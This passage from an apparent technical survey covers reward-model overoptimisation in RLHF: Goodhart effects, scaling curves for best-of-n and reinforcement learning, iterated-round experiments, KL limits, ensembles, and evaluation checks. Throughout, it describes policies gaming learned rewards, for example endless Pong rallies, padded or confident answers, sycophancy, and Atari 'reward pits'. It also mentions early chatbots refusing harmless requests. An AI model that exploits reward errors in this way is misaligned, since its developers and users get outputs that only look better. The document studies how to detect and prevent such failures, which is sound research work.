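More rounds help most when the reward model has the right inputs but has learned to use them wrongly. Once the policy moves the spoon behind the head, raters can compare that clip with one in which the person gets fed, and their answer contradicts the signed distance. The endless volleys in Christiano and colleagues' Pong test suggest what can happen without such corrections. More rounds can't supply a missing input, though. If the reward model's inputs don't include the food, it may score a clean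 delivery and a spill the same, however often raters prefer the clean delivery.

A team can also collect examples that separate the features, such as a spoon on the far side of the mouth or a short answer that is better than a long one. Asking raters for their reasons may also help, as Wang and colleagues' 2026 results with written critiques suggest.

The robotic judges in the 2026 survey have a similar weakness, since their scores tended to rise over time regardless of progress. In successful attempts, time and progress usually increase together. Training clips in which a robot undoes its own work, such as taking a cup back off the shelf, would help a judge distinguish progress from elapsed time.

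## Overoptimisation: policies that exploit errors in the reward model

Even a reward model that is right about almost every output can be unsafe to train on without limit. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, and some outputs score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. At first the policy improves, because most high-scoring outputs are good. With further training, the score keeps rising while the quality falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

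### How selection finds rare mistakes

Suppose that the gold rewards of a policy's outputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (all numbers here are invented). The reward model scores every output correctly except for one in 1,000, which is a string of impressive but empty phrases. Its gold reward is −3, but the reward model gives it 6. The table shows the effect of drawing n outputs and keeping the one the reward model scores highest.

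| Outputs drawn | KL divergence | Chance of keeping an empty output | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 nats | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 10% | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 63% | 5.0 | −0.7 |

On random pairs of outputs, this reward model scores the better one higher 99.8% of the time. A set of 1,000 comparisons would contain about two empty outputs, too few to noticeably affect measured accuracy. Yet taking the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs gives worse results than taking one at random.

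Best-of-n sampling can only pick from what the starting policy writes. Reinforcement learning changes the policy at each step and builds on the changed version, so it can reach outputs that the starting policy would almost never produce and that no rater has judged.

Gao and colleagues distinguish this problem from ordinary noise in the scores. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with a mean of 0, then an output with proxy reward x has an expected gold reward of

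x × Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(noise) ).

With equal variances, an output that scores 3 is worth 1.5 on average. Gold reward still rises, though by less than the score, so this kind of noise can't explain a fall in gold reward. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to outputs outside the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the policy may keep lengthening its answers past the point where length helps.

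### The shape of the curve

To measure the rise and fall, Gao and colleagues used the setup from the first section, in which a reward model with 6 billion parameters stands in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of them. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward under best-of-n sampling follows

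gold reward = d(α − βd).

Here α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. The starting policy has a gold reward of 0. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward is 0.75 at 1 nat, peaks at 1.0 at 4 nats, falls back to 0.75 at 9 nats and reaches 0 at 16 nats. The peak is at d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles the highest gold reward and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs.

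Reaching the peak at 4 nats requires choosing the best of about 147 outputs, and reaching the zero point at 16 nats would require choosing the best of about 24 million. Many teams could sample enough outputs to pass the peak, but few will sample enough to pass the zero point.

The researchers chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 outputs, then tested it on samples of up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula still fitted, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the original data.

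For reinforcement learning, a different formula fits:

gold reward = d(α − β log d).

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 at about 7.4 nats and falls back to zero at about 55 nats. The two formulas use β differently, so their β values can't be compared. The formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to improve the policy, and also to overoptimise it. A policy 10 nats from its start may therefore be past its peak under best-of-n sampling but not yet at its peak under reinforcement learning. The results of the two methods look more alike when plotted against the proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

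Larger reward models had a lower β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000; with fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold reward, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists larger policies among the possible remedies. This experiment gives little support for this remedy, though it compared only two sizes.

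#### Evidence from human comparisons and from DPO

The gold reward in these experiments comes from another model. Yuntao Bai and colleagues came closer to human judgment by splitting a set of human comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They trained a policy on the first reward model and scored it with the second. Lambert recounts that after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. The policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the first half of the data. This test would not reveal errors common to both halves, such as a preference for longer responses shared by all the raters.

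Overoptimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve to methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold standard. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the results support a rise and fall in win rate but don't settle the formula.

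### When the feedback stops

Early experiments with robots and games had already produced poor results when the reward model stopped receiving new judgments. In one version of their method, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The robot tests used 700 simulated comparisons per run, as in the ordinary version, so only the timing changed. The endless rallies in Pong, described in the first section, come from the same test on Atari games. An early policy loses most rallies, so the reward model learns much more from its clips about losing points than about winning them.

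The simulated raters in this test made no mistakes and the amount of feedback was the same, so the failure must come from which clips the raters saw.

Ibarz and colleagues tested a reward model that had already received all its feedback. On nine Atari games, their policies first learned to imitate an expert's demonstrations and then trained with up to 6,800 comparisons. In some runs, software added further pairs, each comparing a demonstration with one of the policy's own clips, and automatically labelled the demonstration as better.

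With only about 1,000 comparisons, most of them from simulated raters, this combination beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The researchers then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new policy on it from scratch.

The new policy did not do significantly better than the original policies in any game, even though its reward model was trained on all the comparisons from the beginning, which one would expect to help. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policy did much worse. The published curves for these games, from one run each, show the predicted reward rising while the actual score falls sharply.

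The frozen reward models had already produced one successful policy. They probably failed the second time because raters had corrected them only on the first policy's behaviour. A new policy behaves differently as it learns, so it encounters different errors, which no rater corrects. A team that publishes or reuses an old reward model should therefore not assume that it is safe to train on just because it once produced a good policy.

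While feedback continued, the loopholes didn't last. Performance sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong, but new comparisons covered the exploitative behaviour once it became common. The researchers conclude that feedback during training is effective at preventing persistent exploitation in Atari games. That conclusion applies to errors that raters can see and are willing to mark down. The "reward pits" in the same study, where raters themselves favoured behaviour that only looked like progress, arose despite continuous feedback.

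### What to carry over from one round to the next

Fresh feedback helps, but a team still has to decide what to do with the old comparisons, the old reward models and the old policy. Gao and colleagues' formula gives a first prediction. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the total distance d, and α and β stay the same in every round, the gold reward becomes

d(α − β log d + β log k).

With α = 1 and β = 0.5 again, a single round eventually reaches a distance at which it has lost all its gains. Covering that distance in two rounds would give a gold reward of 2.6, three rounds would give 4.1, and four would give 5.1. Each extra round adds less than the one before. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, and they warn that the formula must fail once the rounds become very short.

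In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran experiments with four rounds of RLHF in each run. They used small models so that they could do many runs. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human raters and also supplied the gold reward.

1. The current policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the 7-billion-parameter model labels the better one.
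2. A new reward model trains on the comparisons, always starting from the same pretrained network.
3. The policy trains for 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with a very small KL penalty (a β of 0.0001 in the KL-penalised objective).
4. Every 300 steps, the researchers score the policy's responses to 2,000 instructions that it hasn't trained on, using both the proxy and the gold reward.

They repeated most configurations eight times from different random starts. The table below summarises the results after four rounds. The "base policy" is the language model after training on example answers, before any reinforcement learning.

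| Decision | Option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old comparisons | Train on all of them | Highest gold reward, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats |
| | Sample from every round, keeping the total constant | Slightly better than the newest alone |
| | Train on the newest only | Well above a single round |
| Old reward models | Use the newest only | About as good as combining them |
| | Average all the scores | No significant gain with small reward models |
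| | Take the lowest score | Much better with larger reward models |
| | Average the networks' weights | No significant gain except at medium distances |
| Starting policy | Restart from the base policy | Most reliable |
| | Blend the last start with the last result | Improved steadily but stayed behind |
| | Continue from the last result | Failed to recover from early overoptimisation |

#### Old comparisons

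Keeping every comparison gave the clearest improvement, but it also meant the fourth reward model trained on about 4,000 comparisons, while the other two options used 1,000. The researchers connect the result to Gao and colleagues' finding that more data reduces overoptimisation. They didn't test 4,000 comparisons collected all at once from the base policy, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of keeping old data from the benefit of having more data.

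The small batches may also have exaggerated the gain. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 comparisons were too few for a reward model to learn much. If the same threshold applied here, the runs that kept all their comparisons passed it after two or three rounds and the others never did. A team with 50,000 comparisons per round might see a smaller difference.

The option that used only the newest comparisons gives cleaner evidence that repeating the rounds helps. Its fourth reward model had no more data than its first, and the policy restarted from the same place, but the results were much better. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold reward fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth. The comparisons had improved because they came from a policy trained in earlier rounds, so they covered the kind of output that training leads to. This option had only four repeats instead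 of eight.

#### Old reward models

Combining reward models from different rounds was meant to keep the benefits of old data without retraining on it. With the 70-million-parameter reward models, no combination clearly beat using the newest model alone. This may be because the combined models weren't equally accurate. The first round's reward model was trained only on the base policy's responses, and averaging gives its scores for much later responses the same weight as the newest model's.

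With reward models of 160 million parameters, average and lowest scores both improved a lot, and by the fourth round they came close to those of the runs that kept all the comparisons. Larger reward models were better under every option. Both sizes are tiny by current standards, so the ranking of these methods could change again with models of several billion parameters.

#### The starting policy

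Continuing from the previous policy keeps the training already done, but it also keeps the effects of overoptimisation. Runs that continued this way overoptimised in the first two rounds, and their average gold reward was no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Runs that used the same sampling of old comparisons but restarted from the base policy improved in every round, so the difference comes from the starting point.

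One reason is that an overoptimised policy produces much less varied text. Raters then see near-copies of the same bad response, and training has few better alternatives to reinforce. The policy also started each round far from the base policy, because the penalty applied only to distance from its latest starting point.

The blended option averages the weights of two networks. If the last round started from weights A and finished at weights B, the next one starts from

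(1 − η)A + ηB,

where η is between 0 and 1. Setting η to 1 means continuing from the previous policy. Blending improved from round to round on average, although it couldn't rescue the runs that had overoptimised badly. It did much better with the larger reward model, and the researchers suggest that it might catch up with restarting after more rounds.

These results conflict less than they seem to with Gao and colleagues' formula, which assumes that each round continues from the last. The formula predicts gains from rounds that stop early, whereas Wolf and colleagues ran each round for a fixed number of steps, well past the peak. Their result is strong evidence against continuing from an overoptimised policy, but weaker evidence against continuing from one whose training stopped in time.

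Restarting also has drawbacks, because the policy has to relearn everything in each round and can only move as far from the base policy as one round of training allows.

#### What four rounds didn't fix

In the best configuration, the gap between proxy and gold reward shrank with every round. Most methods gained little after the third round. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every option.

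The researchers also compared the whole distribution of proxy rewards with that of gold rewards, after putting both on the same scale. Two reward functions can have similar averages and still disagree about the highest-scoring responses, which matter most because training favours them. The distributions grew more alike at first, then moved apart as the policy went further from the base policy. This happened in every round, though much faster in the first.

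Repeated rounds let the policy move further from its starting point before the reward model became unsafe to optimise against, but they did not remove that limit. Four rounds are too few to tell whether the remaining gap would eventually close.

### What simulated, unchanging raters leave untested

Wolf and colleagues' simulated rater applies the same standard in every round, never tires and can't be influenced by the policy. Its judgments are correct by definition, because the model that labels the comparisons also defines the gold reward. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their work. Their curves measure the gap between the reward model and the raters, but not any gap between the raters' answers and what the raters want.

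The gap between raters' judgments and the true quality of answers could grow while the gap between the reward model and those judgments shrinks. If raters overrate confident answers, each new batch of comparisons teaches the reward model to copy that bias more exactly. A graph of proxy reward against raters' judgments would show steady improvement over the rounds, as Wolf and colleagues' graphs do, while the policy becomes more overconfident.

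Changes in raters' standards could also affect the advice to keep every comparison. The extra data might still be worth having, but this experiment can't show how far standards would have to shift before old comparisons do more harm than good. It also can't show what happens when raters disagree, since it had only one rater.

Another reason for caution is that many of the differences between options appeared beyond a KL divergence of 50 nats, and the first-round collapse came at around 200. Ziegler and colleagues held their story-writing policies to between 6 and 10 nats. These figures aren't directly comparable, because KL divergence depends on response length and training method, but a project with a strong KL penalty may never reach the divergences at which the choice of option matters most.

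### Limiting the distance

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the gold reward peaks. A KL penalty does this indirectly. Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that it gives no further protection, though teams often treat it as a protection in its own right. When they varied the penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold reward at a given distance. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given distance, but the chapter gives no experiment to support this. Gao and colleagues note that their result may depend heavily on the training settings.

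To use a limit, a team has to know where to put it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from the number of comparisons. They treat training as picking the best response from a large pool whose gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence, the gain in average gold reward can't exceed

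σ √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where p is the share of the judged responses that are relevant to a new prompt.

The limit depends on M because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and the data don't distinguish among the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. The best of m random draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. K limits how selective the policy can be, since always picking the best of m responses takes up to log m nats.

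If p is 1, then 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations and a million allow at most 5.4, so a thousand times as much data raises the maximum gain by less than 40%. The sensible KL limit also grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so it roughly doubles between 1,000 comparisons and a million. Beyond that limit, the policy is selecting on differences that the data can't support.

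The researchers tested how the peak gold reward grows with the amount of data, M. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, growth with the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for the square root of M, and 57% for M itself. The experiment clearly rules out the last two. It distinguishes between the first two only for the larger proxies with error-free labels. When the researchers added random errors to the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

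They increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so part of the growth may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

This is more useful for adjusting a limit than for setting the first one, because nobody knows p in advance. It also doesn't cover repeated rounds, because the proof assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the results of earlier comparisons, and in repeated rounds those results shape the policy that generates the responses. The tests used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing responses. Reinforcement learning increases KL divergence much faster, so a limit that suits best-of-n sampling will probably be too strict for it.

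### Ensembles and corrections for known faults

An ensemble of reward models can help when its members make different mistakes. Suppose three models give an ordinary summary scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and a strange one 0, 1 and 6 (invented numbers). The strange summary has the higher average, 2.33 to 2.0. Using the lowest score as the reward instead puts the ordinary summary ahead, 1.9 to 0, because an output then gets a high reward only if every model scores it highly.

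This may explain why averaging has a weaker record than more cautious rules. Wolf and colleagues found no significant gain from averaging with small reward models, and report that Coste and colleagues found the same in a single round. Wolf and colleagues describe ensembles combined with cautious scoring as promising. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

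Cautious scoring also has drawbacks. It gives the policy less credit for good outputs that are merely unfamiliar, and every reward model in the ensemble has to score every output during training. Averaging the models' weights into one network avoids the repeated scoring, but in Wolf and colleagues' tests it didn't clearly improve on the newest reward model alone.

Correcting a single known fault takes fewer resources, but the policy may exploit another one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a correction for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Without the correction, smaller models and models with a tighter KL limit relied more on length.

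Perhaps no fixed reward model can be optimised safely without a limit. Lambert argues that overoptimisation is unavoidable when the reward is a learned model. Aouad and colleagues cite a stricter 2022 result by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, which shows that, apart from trivial cases, a proxy that no policy can exploit must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. Training a reward model on a few thousand comparisons can't guarantee that it will do this.

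The best-supported combination for a team running the loop is to keep all the comparisons, restart from the base policy and stop each round early. An ensemble with cautious scoring is worth adding if the reward models are large enough to benefit and the extra computation is acceptable. The ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members share, such as a preference for length learned from the same comparisons. Correcting that mistake requires raters who don't share the preference to judge the current policy's outputs that the reward model scores highest.

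## Checking the loop after each round

A rising proxy reward isn't proof that a round helped, because overoptimisation also makes it rise. In *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), Lambert and Calandra link several faults of early chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests, to the assumption that a policy improves whenever its reward rises. Five checks can test this assumption. The first is of the raters, because most of the later checks rely on their judgments.

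### Agreement on repeated items

Raters judge some pairs twice without being told. If their answers within one round conflict more than usual, they may be tired, careless or confused by the instructions. If their answers are consistent within the round but differ from those they gave in earlier rounds, their standards have probably changed.

The repeated pairs should stay the same from round to round, because a better policy tends to produce responses that are closer in quality. Agreement on new pairs can therefore fall even when raters are as careful as before. With 100 repeated pairs and 80% agreement, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the check will detect a serious problem but not a slight decline. It also misses any bias that raters apply consistently.

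### The reward model on fresh outputs

Next, raters compare pairs of outputs from the new policy on randomly chosen prompts. The team counts how often the reward model gives the higher score to the output the rater preferred. A fall in accuracy suggests that the policy's outputs now differ too much from those the reward model was trained on. Comparisons held out from earlier rounds can't reveal this, because they contain an older policy's outputs.

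Reward models rarely approach 100% accuracy on human comparisons. Lambert and Calandra give 60% to 75% as the usual maximum. If raters split 70 to 30 on every pair, even a perfect reward model matches only 70% of their answers, and two raters agree with each other only 58% of the time. Having several raters judge some of the same pairs shows how much the model can still improve.

Calibration asks whether raters choose an output 80% of the time when the reward model predicts 80%. The Brier score measures this together with accuracy, as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the answer, counted as 1 or 0. Suppose the reward model predicts 90% for 100 pairs, and raters agree with it on 70 (invented numbers). Its Brier score is

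0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25,

the same as for predicting 50% every time. A prediction of 70% would have scored 0.21 with the same accuracy. Overconfidence matters because it exaggerates the reward gap, here 2.2 instead of 0.85, and so pushes the policy too hard towards the favoured output.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a useful test with questions that have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong is larger than any gap among the right answers.

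The team should also calculate accuracy for each subgroup of raters, allowing for the wide margins of error in small groups. An overall accuracy of 70% can mean 75% for four-fifths of the raters and 50%, no better than guessing, for the rest. Averages over types of prompt can also hide weaknesses. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories of prompt predicted the trained policy's quality better than its average accuracy did.

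This check misses any bias that the reward model shares with the raters. A few hundred random pairs will also contain few or none of the rare outputs that a policy could learn to exploit.

### Pairs that differ only in length or tone

For the third check, the reward model scores the padded answers suggested earlier for testing raters, along with the originals. A second set pairs a cautious answer with a confident one that makes the same claims. The team tracks the average difference in score between the two versions. If padding adds 0.1 to the score in the first round and 0.4 in the third, the bias is growing. A stricter version of the second set pairs a correct but hesitant answer with a confident wrong one.

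Once the pairs exist, the test needs no further judgments. It can also expose a bias that every rater shares, because whoever wrote the pairs knows how the versions differ. *RM-Bench* (2024), a public benchmark built on the same idea, uses subtle differences in content and variations in style.

Tracking the policy's outputs is also useful. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their reward by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

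These pairs reveal only the biases that someone thought to test, which in OpenAI's checks on the GPT-4o update didn't include sycophancy.

### A blind comparison with the previous policy

The most direct check is to ask people whether they prefer the new policy's answers or the previous policy's. Both policies answer the same new prompts, and raters see the answers in random order without knowing which policy wrote them. The raters should be people whose judgments were not used to train the reward model, because the policy may have learned the original raters' particular tastes, and they would then overstate its improvement.

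In this invented example, new raters make 400 comparisons after each round. The same reward model scores all the policies, and the starting policy has a score of 0.

| Round | Proxy score | Win rate implied by the proxy | Human win rate over the previous policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 69% | 62% | 57% to 67% |
| 2 | 1.3 | 62% | 55% | 50% to 60% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 65% | 49% | 44% to 54% |

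The third column gives a rough prediction of the human result, calculated by putting each round's increase in the proxy score into the Bradley–Terry formula. The first round clearly helped, and the second probably did. The third round shows no gain, although the proxy score rose more than in the second. The gap between predicted and actual win rates also grew from 7 points to 16, which suggests that the reward model has become less reliable on the new policy's outputs.

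The margin is about 5 points, so the third policy could still be slightly better or worse than the second. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,400 comparisons. These margins assume independent judgments, so they are too narrow if a few raters made most of the judgments.

Comparing each policy only with the one from the previous round can hide a slow decline. If each new policy wins 48% of its comparisons for five rounds in a row, each result would look like a tie, but under the Bradley–Terry model the last policy would win only 40% of the time against the one before the decline began. Also running a smaller comparison with a fixed older policy guards against this.

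*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar divergence within a single training run. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from a separate gold model fell from 803 to 502. If these ratings use the usual Elo scale, the later version would beat the earlier one 72% of the time when judged by the reward model, but only 15% of the time when judged by the gold model. Because the gold ratings also came from a model, the result doesn't establish that people would have judged the later version to be worse.

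A blind comparison can detect a failed round whatever the cause, but it doesn't identify the cause. It also misses faults that people can't spot in the time they have, such as those that fooled Wen and colleagues' evaluators. It misses rare harms too, because they affect too few prompts to change the win rate.

### The highest-scoring outputs

Finally, someone with time to check facts should read the outputs that the reward model scores highest. They may find an exploit before training makes it more common.

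In the previous section's example, one output in every 1,000 was empty, and the reward model gave it a score of 6. If the team generates 10,000 outputs and sorts them by score, about ten will be empty. Those will almost certainly rank at the top, because ordinary outputs almost never score that high.

The check misses good outputs that the reward model scores too low, so it helps to read some of the lowest-scoring ones as well. It also can't find exploits that the current policy never produces.

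Some reward models let a team inspect the rules behind the scores. Bewley and colleagues examined one of their reward trees, with 17 groups of steps, for a task in which one simulated aircraft follows another. The tree correctly gave low rewards below an altitude of 50. It did not capture the ideal distance of 20, since the smallest distance in any of its rules was 43.3. It also used features that were absent from the true reward.

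The researchers could trace these scores back to the data. The low reward below the altitude limit was consistent with all 49 comparisons between trajectories that crossed the limit and trajectories that visited the neighbouring group. Another group had a suspiciously high reward because it contained a single step from one otherwise good trajectory. A team could correct this kind of error by collecting comparisons that cover that situation.

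The trees were more transparent than neural networks but performed worse. On the three aircraft tasks, policies trained with trees typically fell short of a policy trained on the true reward by 4% to 12% of the gap between that policy and a random one. Policies trained with neural networks fell short by at most about 1%. The preferences were simulated. The method also needs meaningful features such as altitude, which are harder to define for text.

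For text, reward models that write out their reasons offer a partial substitute. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one policy with each of two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

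The two reward models' reasons had differed all along. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. For instance, a reward model might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply but give its bullet points as the reason. Two reward models are too few to show that bad reasons caused the collapse, and another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, both wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches. A written reason may also not reflect how the model reached its choice. Even so, reading a sample of reasons takes little effort and can reveal faults that don't show up in accuracy.

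### Stopping, rolling back or collecting more

After the third round in the example, the team should keep the second policy in use. Raters can't tell the second and third policies apart, but the third has moved further from the base policy, where the reward model is less reliable. The third policy's outputs are still useful as training data because they include ones the reward model overrates. Raters can compare its highest-scoring outputs with the second policy's answers, and the team can then refit the reward model and start the next round from the base policy.

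The third round may also have improved the policy at first and then made it worse. If the team saved versions of the policy during training, it can test earlier ones. But choosing the version with the highest win rate tends to overstate how good it is. If five versions are all as good as the previous policy, the highest of their win rates against it will average about 53% with 400 comparisons each. The chosen version therefore needs a fresh set of comparisons.

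The other checks help to decide what data to collect:

- If agreement on repeated items has fallen, the team should fix the instructions or shorten the sessions before it refits anything.
- If the reward model has become less accurate on fresh outputs, it needs comparisons of those outputs.
- If the reward model still predicts the original raters well but new raters don't prefer the policy, more comparisons from the original raters will probably repeat the problem. The team needs different raters, or more time and evidence for each judgment.
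- If every check looks good and the win rate is still near 50%, the current prompts and raters may have little left to teach. Harder prompts or expert raters might help.

One round without improvement is weak evidence that the loop is finished. The team has a much better reason to stop if it corrects the problems it found and a second round still brings no improvement.

### What reward-model benchmarks predict

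Testing a reward model on a public benchmark takes much less compute than using the model to train a policy. The first widely used benchmark was RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Each prompt came with a better and a worse response, which often differed in a checkable way, such as a bug in a program. Guessing scored 50%, and the best of more than 80 models in the original study scored 89%.

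A reward model's high benchmark score was a poor guide to the quality of the policy trained with it. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models, most of which scored high on RewardBench, to choose training pairs for the same language model. They trained a separate policy on each set of pairs with DPO, and users of Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, compared the results blind. After 12,190 votes, four of the nine policies ranked no higher than the starting model. The best policy's lead corresponds to a win rate of about 55% against the starting model. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the policies' rankings.

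Accuracy on the researchers' own set of human preferences had a higher correlation, up to 0.80 when they focused on each reward model's weakest categories. However, the researchers tried many measures on only nine policies, so the best correlation is probably too high.

RewardBench 2 made the test harder by using mostly new prompts and asking for the best of four responses. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and the quality of responses chosen by best-of-16 sampling. The scores were much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. In tests with 17 reward models, they helped to identify the bad models, but models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they came from a different base model than the policy or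 had been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying a good reward model's training recipe rather than using the model itself.

Later, *Nemotron-Cascade* found that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a better policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models predict individual users' preferences. Its rankings correlated only 0.26 with results from best-of-n sampling and 0.37 with those from reinforcement learning, though these figures appear to come from just six reward models.

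*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation. Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but the effect of an error depends on the policy. If the policy almost never produces an output, a wrong score for it has little effect at first. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help, by keeping the policy from settling on it. The proofs don't rule out the exploits described above, because they cover a simplified policy with a single prompt and their guarantee about rare outputs weakens exponentially as training continues. In experiments with language models, measures that accounted for the harm of each error usually predicted the policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

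Benchmarks are useful for rejecting bad reward models before the first round, but they can't show whether a later round helped, because the responses in them stay the same while the policy changes.

### Forecasting the gain from repeated ratings

An October 2026 paper tries to predict how much people will benefit from training on a reward before the training starts. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, start with a set of outputs that each have a proxy score and at least two human ratings. They model training with the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which weights outputs by exp(score/β), and let β gradually fall. If d is the KL divergence from the original weights, the gain in average human rating is approximately

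gain = A√d + Bd.

A is √2 times the correlation between proxy scores and human ratings, times the standard deviation of those ratings. B corrects for the curve bending as the weight moves to the highest-scoring outputs, and a negative B means the gain is starting to level off. With invented values of 0.5 for the correlation, 1 for the standard deviation and −0.4 for B, the predicted gain at 0.1 nats is 0.22 − 0.04, or 0.18.

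The researchers estimated A and B from 30% of the outputs in each dataset and predicted the gain on the rest. The proxy was either one rater's scores or GPT-4o's. The table gives the average errors at 0.1 nats, in each dataset's own units.

| Data and proxy | Actual gain | Error, A and B | Error, A only | Error, rater reliability only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, one rater | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
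| News summaries, GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.151 |
| Translations, one rater | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 | 0.623 |
| Stories, one rater | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.021 |

The forecasts with both terms were off by 4% to 17% of the actual gain. In the last column, the GPT-4o forecast based on reliability alone was further off than predicting no gain at all, which is why agreement between raters is only a first check. Some standard curve-fitting methods did about as well as the formula, so its main advantage is simplicity.

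These tests reweighted existing outputs and didn't train a policy. Choi and colleagues also trained a small language model with DPO, using a second reward model in place of human ratings. The policy achieved only about half the gain that ideal reweighting would give at the same distance. The forecast's average error was 0.017 and the gain was 0.021, so the forecast did little better than predicting no gain.

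The researchers checked the formula mainly up to 0.1 nats. Keeping the better of two outputs moves a policy 0.19 nats, and reinforcement learning usually moves it much further. The method therefore can't predict the result of a full round, and the researchers warn that re-estimating A and B isn't enough for interactive training. They also haven't tested the method with comparisons instead of ratings. It could still be useful as a test before training, since rating 300 outputs a second time takes only 300 extra judgments. If A is near zero, the reward model isn't ready to train a policy.
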